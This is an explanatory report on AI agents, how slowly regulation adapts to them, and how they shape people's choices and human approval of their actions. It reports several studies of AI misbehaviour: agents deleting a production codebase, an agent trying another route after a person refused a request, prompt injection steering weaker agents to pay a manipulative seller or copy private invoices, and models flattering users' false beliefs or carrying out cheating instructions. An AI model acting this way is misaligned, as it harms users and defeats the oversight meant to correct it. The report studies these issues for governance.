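# Can policy keep pace with AI agents' effects on human decisions, and what could supplement company self-governance?

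## What AI agents are and why the speed of regulation matters

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses the steps itself and carries them out through software tools, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to write software and run parts of their business, and individuals are starting to use them for errands such as booking holidays or renewing insurance. Most of today's agents run on large language models, as chatbots do, but agents take actions as well as produce text. Public policy has trouble keeping up because legislators and regulators take years to write rules, while companies release new agents every few months. In the meantime, much of the protection people have comes from rules that companies set for themselves.

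### From chatbot to agent

Experts have not agreed on a definition of an agent, as Mohanty (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents*, and a fixed definition soon goes out of date because the underlying models keep changing. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a paper from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, distinguishes agents from chatbots by how they carry out a task. A chatbot answers a query, and searching the web to do so does not by itself make it an agent. An agent plans and acts in a loop. It breaks the goal into smaller tasks, uses other software to carry them out, takes in the results and continues until the job is complete.

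People can ignore a wrong price quoted by a chatbot, but an AI agent can sell goods at that price before anyone steps in. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock to what the staff liked. It also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a PlayStation 5.

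Errors also add up over a long task. One industry leader Mohanty interviewed described the harm as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps, which is a fair approximation when errors are rare. If each step independently has a 1% chance of failing, a twenty-step task will go wrong about 18% of the time. Some of those mistakes are permanent. Another interviewee recalled agents deleting a company's entire production codebase.

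### Goal autonomy and solution autonomy

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy from solution autonomy in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Goal autonomy is the freedom to decide what to aim for, and it stays with the user, the person for whom the agent acts. The user gives the agent solution autonomy, which is the freedom to decide how to achieve that aim. The agent can then choose its means and change them as new information arrives, bring in other AI systems as assistants, and deal directly with outside systems, for instance by making a payment. The user therefore knows what the agent is trying to do but cannot be sure what it will do next.

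Employers face something similar, since they set the task and leave much of the method to their staff. Reed and colleagues think the comparison has limits. An agent may confuse correlation with cause, and its tolerance for risk may differ from the user's in ways that are hard to detect. If someone asks it to explain a decision, it will produce a plausible account that may not reflect how it reached the decision.

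The line between the two kinds of autonomy is also less clear than the definitions make it seem. One of Mohanty's interviewees gave the example of telling an agent "I want to throw a party". The agent can infer the reason for the party, the guest list and the theme, and then send the invitations. The user has formally set the goal, but the agent has decided most of its details. The vaguer the instruction, the more of the goal the agent decides, as well as how to achieve it.

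### An example: moving savings to a better account

Suppose a person has £20,000 in an account that pays little interest and tells a personal AI agent (one that acts for an individual), "Move my savings to a better account." Many people could give this instruction. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), estimates that £300bn sits in low-interest accounts in the UK. The agent would carry out the instruction in five steps.

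| Step | What the agent does | What the person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Searching | Collects offers from banks and comparison sites | Usually nothing |
| Filtering | Discards accounts that fail its criteria, such as the interest rate, access to the money or the minimum deposit | The criteria, if the person stated any; otherwise the agent infers them |
| Recommending | Ranks the remaining accounts and proposes one | Whether to accept, refuse or ask for alternatives |
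| Opening the account | Completes the application and accepts the bank's terms | Whether to approve, if the agent has to ask |
| Moving the money | Orders the transfer | Whether to approve, unless an earlier permission already covers it |

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "better", which the agent might read as "pays the highest rate". It might then choose an account that locks the money away for two years, when the person needs it in the spring for a deposit on a house. The person set the goal and may have approved the transfer, but the agent made the choice that mattered when it filtered out the easy-access accounts, which the person never saw.

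How much the person decides also depends on the agent's design. Mills describes five human roles and illustrates them with similar tasks. An "operator" asks the AI to explain an account's terms. A "collaborator" compares savings products with it. A "consultant" gives preferences while the AI builds a plan for switching. An "approver" signs off a transfer the AI has prepared, and an "observer" lets the AI carry out the transfer and reads the log afterwards. An observer still makes a decision, but does so by setting limits before anyone knows which account the agent will find.

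### Who knows what, and who controls what

Several parties stand behind the savings agent. The developer builds and trains the model. The deployer, perhaps a bank or a budgeting app, adapts the model and offers it to customers. The user is the saver. Then there are people and organisations that the agent affects although they had no part in its work, whom Reed and colleagues call recipients. The saver's spouse, who shares the old account, would be one. (The terms vary. In the EU AI Act the developer is the "provider", and "deployer" covers an organisation that puts a system to use.)

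Knowledge and control are divided among the parties in this chain. According to Reed and colleagues, the developer knows the model's limitations and how it tends to fail, but not how people will use it. The deployer adapts the agent to the setting where harm could occur, but often has less technical skill than the developer. The user knows the most about the purpose and the least about the model's weaknesses. In the savings example, the spouse knows nothing until the money has gone. Only the saver knows about the house, and perhaps only the developer knows, from testing, that the model favours headline interest rates. The deployer controls the ranking of accounts, which could reflect undisclosed partnerships, a risk the DRCF warns of for agents generally.

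Better communication would solve part of this problem, because companies often keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons. But Reed and colleagues add that a company may be unaware of a risk it has created, and that some risks arise only when one company's component interacts with another's. Nobody could have warned of these risks, which makes it harder for the law to hold any single party responsible.

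### Self-governance, binding law and guidance

Three kinds of rule apply to these companies. Self-governance means rules that a company sets and enforces for itself, such as safety frameworks, usage policies and internal monitoring. Binding law imposes duties that a court or public authority can enforce. Non-binding guidance sets out what a public body recommends or expects, but creates no duties of its own. Discussion papers from regulators can be weaker still. For example, the DRCF states at the front of its paper on agents that the paper should not be read as current or future policy.

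If the company behind the budgeting app promises that the app will ask before every transfer, that promise is self-governance, and the company may be able to drop it in the next update. A bank that offers the same agent must also comply with the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their customers. Voluntary and binding rules can overlap. The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act is voluntary, but Gardhouse and colleagues explain that it gives developers of general-purpose models detailed guidance on how to meet their binding duties under the Act.

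People disagreed about how far to rely on companies well before agents became common. Eric Schmidt, Google's former executive chairman, argued that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and that companies should define reasonable boundaries themselves. Brookings' 2023 commentary *The three challenges of AI regulation* replied that digital platforms had enjoyed the same freedom for twenty years, and that loss of privacy and manipulation of users had followed. That record is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show how well AI companies keep their own commitments.

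### How capable and widespread agents are in late 2026

Agents can now work alone for much longer than they could two years ago. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks by how long a person would need to complete them. According to figures Mills cites, the length of task that leading models complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. By late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A 50% success rate can be useful to a programmer who tests the result, but it would be too low for an agent moving someone's savings.

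Adoption is furthest along inside companies. In a 2026 survey that Mills cites, more than half of the financial firms were piloting or deploying agents, which had hardly appeared in such surveys two years earlier. Most of these uses were narrow and under human oversight. The DRCF found in March 2026 that most agents handled only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim, under close supervision.

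Consumer finance is moving more slowly. In the United States, the investment platforms Robinhood and Public let customers connect their own agents and have them trade. In Britain, Lloyds began testing AI that helps people manage their money with its employees in late 2025. According to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the bank could one day invest customers' savings automatically in tax-free accounts if they agree beforehand. In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the Mills Review, 36% said they would use an AI that reviewed their accounts and made recommendations, 30% one that acted but asked permission each time, and 20% one that acted by itself towards goals they had set. One adult in five is a large potential market, though survey answers about a product people have never used are weak evidence of what they will do.

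### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The case for it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) is that computing power and biological knowledge were growing exponentially while legislatures, regulatory agencies and courts were reacting more slowly than in earlier decades. In one of Marchant's examples, the US Congress tied air pollution requirements to the existing ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Marchant's suggested remedies included laws that expire unless legislators renew them, regular compulsory reviews and self-regulation.

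Agents fit this description well. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before agents were in wide use, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it rests on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026, during work on a single review. Existing law may still apply to agents, and the DRCF's members agree that agents fall within existing UK regimes. But MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that the forum has also written that these challenges are outpacing existing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control.

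In the introduction to Marchant and colleagues' book, Andrew Askland argues that if lawmakers wait until a technology is close to use and its effects are clearer, they will have more to learn in less time. By then the technology may also be "locked in", meaning that other systems depend on it so heavily that changing it is difficult or impossible.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the same problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course, but nobody knows enough about the harm it will do to justify stepping in. Later the harm is plain, but businesses and habits have grown up around the technology. In Collingridge's words, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become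 costly and slow". Rather than giving up on control, he advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later.

Experience since 1980 supports the milder reading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, cites civil aviation, where fatal accidents have declined for decades, and pollution control, where regulators often started late and then caught up. Control has proved harder where the danger depends on how people and institutions respond to an invention, or where the invention is a broad and loosely defined capability. Agents look hard to control for both reasons, because the model that moves savings can also write code or book flights, and its effects depend on how savers and banks respond.

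Mills raises one such effect. If enough people delegated their finances to agents, the agents could continuously move money between accounts to get the best return, which could in theory change how banks price savings. Nobody can measure this effect while few savers use such agents. By the time most savers do, banks will have set their rates and built their systems around constant switching, so a regulator who wants agents to pause before each transfer will have to change the whole market.

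## How agents change the way people decide

An AI agent can narrow a person's options before they see them, advise them, write for them, or decide and act in their place. Sellers and other agents can influence what the agent does. A person who hands over a task for long enough may also get worse at it.

The evidence on these effects is uneven. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites a review of more than 100 experiments in which people worked with AI, only a small share of which gave the AI real authority to decide. What researchers know about people comes mostly from chatbots that give advice, and what they know about agents comes mostly from simulated markets, where they can count what the agents buy but the purchases affect no one.

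### Filtering the options

When an agent filters options, the person doesn't see the ones it removed, as with the easy-access accounts in the savings example. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a theoretical model of online shopping, distinguishes two degrees of filtering. An AI assistant changes which products the shopper compares, while an AI agent picks one product and the shopper only approves or refuses the purchase.

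Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* to study how three models choose products. Each trial showed the agent eight products of one type, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four, and asked it to choose one that would suit a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, which let them isolate the effect of each.

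The agents generally preferred cheaper, better-rated and more-reviewed products, as a sensible shopper would, but a product's position on the page also strongly affected their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often when the same product moved to the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand half of the page. When Claude or GPT-4.1 was the buyer, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price without losing sales. Labels and small differences in rating also had large effects. The table shows what happens to a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

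| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A shopper who saw only the final choice would not notice that the agent favoured certain positions on the page. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce this bias, and it persisted when they read a plain ranked list instead of a web page. When the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the preview version, the model's preference flipped from the bottom row to the top, so an update could change what people bought without their knowing. The agents also missed some bargains. When one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

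Human shoppers also favour the top of a page, but Allouah and colleagues did not run the same test on people, so their results don't show whether shoppers would do better alone. They did find that choices varied by model. Claude chose one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while the other two models chose it in about 25%. A reasonable inference is that such quirks would shift whole markets if millions of people shopped through the same few models.

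In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft-led team (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with agents acting for both buyers and sellers. Each of up to 100 simulated customers had an assistant agent, and each of up to 300 simulated restaurants or contractors had a service agent. A customer might want a particular dish from a place with live music, and the assistant had to search, ask questions, weigh the offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as the value of the customer's need minus the price, counting the value as zero if any required item or feature was missing.

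Every model showed a strong bias toward the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. A business in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving its food. Longer lists of search results also made the choices worse. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. People who assume that an agent has looked at every option may therefore be wrong, and they have no easy way to check.

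People could protect themselves by picking an agent that knows their tastes, but they often misjudge which agent that is. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could delegate to an agent that learned from their past choices or to one that followed their written instructions. About 82% picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but those expectations were often wrong. For about three-quarters of participants, past choices conveyed their preferences at least as well as instructions did.

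### Giving advice

An AI that only gives advice leaves the choice with the person, but the person may still stop working out their own answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call this "cognitive surrender", adopting the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using a version of a test in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

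Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after it had misled them. In the third experiment, some participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was correct. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, this raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. So people check more when they have a reason to, but these participants still accepted most of the wrong advice.

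A defender of deference could cite the same numbers. If access to the chatbot raises accuracy by 25 points when it is right and lowers it by 15 when it is wrong, access raises average accuracy as long as the chatbot is right more than about 38% of the time. Current models easily beat that on puzzles of this kind, so a person who trusted one would usually do better with it than without it. Deference does more harm on questions where the model is often wrong and the person can't tell.

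People also act on AI advice in personal matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. They don't accept all advice, however. In an experiment the paper also cites, few people adopted moral advice that the AI had justified badly. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which people spent four days reflecting on their careers, either in conversation with an agent that ran on GPT-4o or in a written journal. Those who talked to the agent ended less committed to their career plans. This change isn't necessarily harmful, since their plans may have needed reconsidering, but the agent may also have unsettled them for no good reason.

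### Disempowerment potential in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often AI distorts people's decisions in daily life, which laboratory tasks can't show. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which gave the team access to the data but also meant the company was helping to assess its own product.

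They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could move someone in any of those directions, and the researchers rated each kind separately:

- Reality distortion potential: the conversation could leave the person with false beliefs, for example that a forest due for clearing is only degraded scrubland.
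- Value judgment distortion potential: the person leaves moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the person hands over decisions or actions that express their values, for example by sending a partner messages that the AI wrote word for word.

One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a check, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

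Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Each of the other two kinds appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. At these rates, 100 million conversations a day would still include about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common in personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of use.

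Claude seldom invented facts in conversations with the potential to distort users' view of reality. More often it agreed with users' beliefs, including beliefs that colleagues or the intelligence services were persecuting them. In other conversations it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote a complete break-up script. Users mostly asked for this kind of help and seldom pushed back.

The study measures the potential for harm because the researchers could rarely see what users valued or what they did after closing the chat. The researchers compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's access to medicine and shapes how the patient understands the illness. Whether this harms the patient depends on how the doctor uses that power. The researchers did find some direct signs of harm. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having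 acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a marked rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, which a new release alone would not explain. A shift towards riskier topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or fewer people may have rated ordinary conversations as the models made fewer plain mistakes, leaving a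 larger share of troubling ones. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to exchanges with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. Approval fell below average when users had acted or judged in a way that went against their values, which they often regretted. It stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trains its models to win approval therefore has an incentive to allow such exchanges. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

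All of this concerns conversations, where the user still has to send the message or leave the partner. The definition applies to agents because it covers actions that someone else takes on a person's behalf, but the rates may not apply to them. An agent could act against its user's values without any conversation that researchers could check for regret. But many errands that people give to agents, such as renewing insurance, raise few questions about values.

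### Acting in the person's place

Once an agent acts alone, the person no longer sees the exchanges that led to the result. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude trade their belongings for a week. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals with no human sign-off, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

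The company also ran three parallel versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, including the original, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

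People with the weaker agent, Haiku, mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 participants who used Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This was a small pilot among volunteers from an AI company, but it measured real preferences over real goods. Someone who bargains badly in person hears the other side's offers and may learn from them, while someone with a weak agent just gets a finished deal that looks fair.

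Delegating a task can also make people more willing to ask for dishonest results. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people roll a die in private and paid them from one cent for reporting a one to six cents for reporting a six. About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Others had a machine report for them. About 75% of them were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for every number, about half when they chose example data to train the machine, and about 15% when they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost identically to those who delegated in the first.

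The researchers' explanation is that cheating feels worse when people have to spell it out, and a vague goal lets them leave the details to the machine without looking too closely. But when participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked more of it from machines than from human helpers. The difference was small in a similar experiment on tax, where participants told machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and humans 85.0%.

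The bigger difference was in how often agents obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they would have earned more by complying. The AI models carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice experiment. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now old, and current models may refuse more often. But warnings worked best on GPT-4, the oldest of the four, so newer models won't necessarily refuse more. A human assistant who refuses also makes the employer reconsider, which a person whose agent always complies may never do.

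It is less clear how much an agent's behavior reflects its user's character. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain hard got no better prices than the others once Anthropic had adjusted for their higher asking prices. By contrast, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results still varied substantially depending on who had delegated to the agent.

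### Steering by sellers and other agents

When a customer shops through an AI agent, a seller can try to influence the agent instead of the customer. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. The customer would never have read either version. On average, this raised the product's market share by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. About three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

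Some sellers will try to manipulate agents. Bansal and colleagues tested this in their simulated market by having businesses claim fake awards, invent customer reviews and spread alarm about competitors. They also tried prompt injection, which is planting text that the agent mistakes for an instruction, such as an order to always choose a particular restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did not, and prompt injection often led them to send every payment to the manipulative business. Better models seem to help, but the user of a weak one would see only a completed order, with no sign that the agent had been manipulated.

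An agent can also reveal information its user would rather keep private. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) gave a buying agent a written profile of its customer and let it talk to a seller. From the dialogue alone, the seller's side could estimate almost exactly how much the customer was willing to pay, although the agent never stated it. Alavi and Nozari argue that no change to the agent's instructions would prevent this, because the agent leaks the information by acting like its customer. They measured only what a seller could learn, but it is reasonable to infer that sellers would use it to charge each customer more.

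Companies can also use the AI to steer the person directly. In an experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one in five products was sponsored, so random choice would have led people to a sponsored product about 20% of the time. When a chatbot only listed sponsored products first, participants chose one 26.8% of the time, not significantly more than with an ordinary search page. When the chatbot promoted those products, 55.5% of participants chose one, even though the researchers had warned them and the products carried a "Sponsored" label.

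Chatbots' ability to persuade people has limits. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment for which researchers recruited 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

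Some of the gap between these experiments may arise because a political opinion differs from a choice between two similar products. Agents that buy on a person's behalf present another difficulty, because a seller who influences the agent doesn't have to persuade the person.

### Losing practice

People who hand over a task also stop practising it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how quickly this could matter. In their first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. Some had a GPT-5 assistant for the first 12, then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 20% of those problems, compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

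That comparison was flawed because the researchers had excluded people who could not solve three of the first 12 problems, and the assistant could help weak participants pass this test. In a second experiment with 667 people, they checked everyone's ability before introducing the assistant. The gap in correct answers shrank to 71% against 77% but remained significant, while the gap in skipped problems was no longer significant.

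How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Among those who said they mainly asked it for answers, the share of problems solved correctly fell to 65%. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. The groups had started at similar levels, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so this part of the study can't prove that asking for answers caused the decline. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse once they had to work without it. A version designed to guide students partly reduced the harm.

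Both experiments tested people very soon after they had help with school mathematics. The idea that years of using agents would weaken a professional's judgment is still mostly an inference. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly relied on AI became worse at diagnosis without it, but Liu and colleagues consider that evidence largely correlational.

People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only when they needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. By that standard, a saver loses little by forgetting how to fill in an application form, but still needs to know how to compare accounts to tell whether the agent chose well.

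### What people gain by delegating

The most obvious benefit of agents is that they can do tasks people neglect because the effort outweighs the reward, such as moving money out of a poor account or selling the bike in the garage. Most participants in Project Deal said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Companies may benefit similarly. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that agents could bargain with suppliers too small to justify a human negotiator's time.

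Agents can widen choice as well as narrow it. Amazon's "Buy for Me" shows shoppers products from merchants outside Amazon's own marketplace and can buy them for the shopper. In a simulation by Bansal and colleagues, the strongest models came close to the best possible result for customers when they were given the three best-matching businesses. Even with an ordinary keyword search, the leading models did better than simply buying from the cheapest business with the right items on its menu. The researchers did not compare the agents with human shoppers, and nobody has yet shown how much money agents save people in practice.

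People can also make a considered choice to hand over a decision. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as a problem in itself, and people reasonably defer to doctors all the time. Deference becomes a problem when the result doesn't fit the person's own values, so someone who cares little about insurance may lose nothing by letting an agent choose it.

Most people seem to want to delegate part of a decision but not all of it. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before, many respondents wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final say. However, an agent that asks people to confirm every purchase gives back some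 of the work they wanted to delegate.

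## How well human approval of agents' actions works

Before an agent does something with outside consequences, such as sending a file or paying a bill, it usually asks a person for approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most common safeguard on agents. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before important actions and they could stop it at any point. Lawmakers also rely on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to oversee high-risk systems (Browne, Capel and colleagues, *Double Agents*, 2026).

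Approval is popular partly because it is easy to build. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done.

How often an agent asks for approval depends on how much autonomy it has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the same roles as the Mills Review, from operator (level 1) to observer (level 5), according to the blogger Changkun's summary. The approver role is level 4. A person whose agent asks before every command is nominally an approver but has a workload closer to an operator's.

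### What a reviewer needs

A person can stop a harmful action only if they have the information to recognise it, the skill to judge it, enough time, and the authority to refuse.

Approval requests often lack the information a reviewer needs to judge them. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoices into a file, and the agent later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the contents came from.

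Hossain and colleagues tested how much extra information helps by having 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, including file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
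| The above, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The best display more than halved the mistakes and doubled the time. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last two displays contained the same facts, and the difference between their results could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Most agents in use show people far less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that the typical prompt is a raw command on a single line.

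How well people catch an agent's errors also depends on their skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained an error that passed the automatic checks. Beginners fixed 17% of these errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent almost 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and under six on those where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

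Reviewers also need their refusals to have an effect. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent tried another route, and the programmer could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. Passi and Singh warn that reviewers without real authority become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they could not prevent. They want the companies that deploy agents to give reviewers time, training and the power to intervene.

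### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue occurs when people receive so many requests that they stop examining them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do object to some requests, although a plan gives them more to disagree with.

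Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

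There are three reasons to treat these figures with care. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than people who were. Those who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the decline. And Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the barest display. But half of their requests were unsafe and they had no other work to do, whereas real users rarely see a dangerous request and are busy with something else when they do. Anthropic's test is closer to those conditions.

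By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do (some reports involved both).

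*Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. If a tired user clicks "allow" 50 times, an agent that learns permissions from past behaviour could treat those clicks as a preference and stop asking.

### Automation bias

People can approve too readily even when they get few requests. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. People are more prone to it when the machine is usually right.

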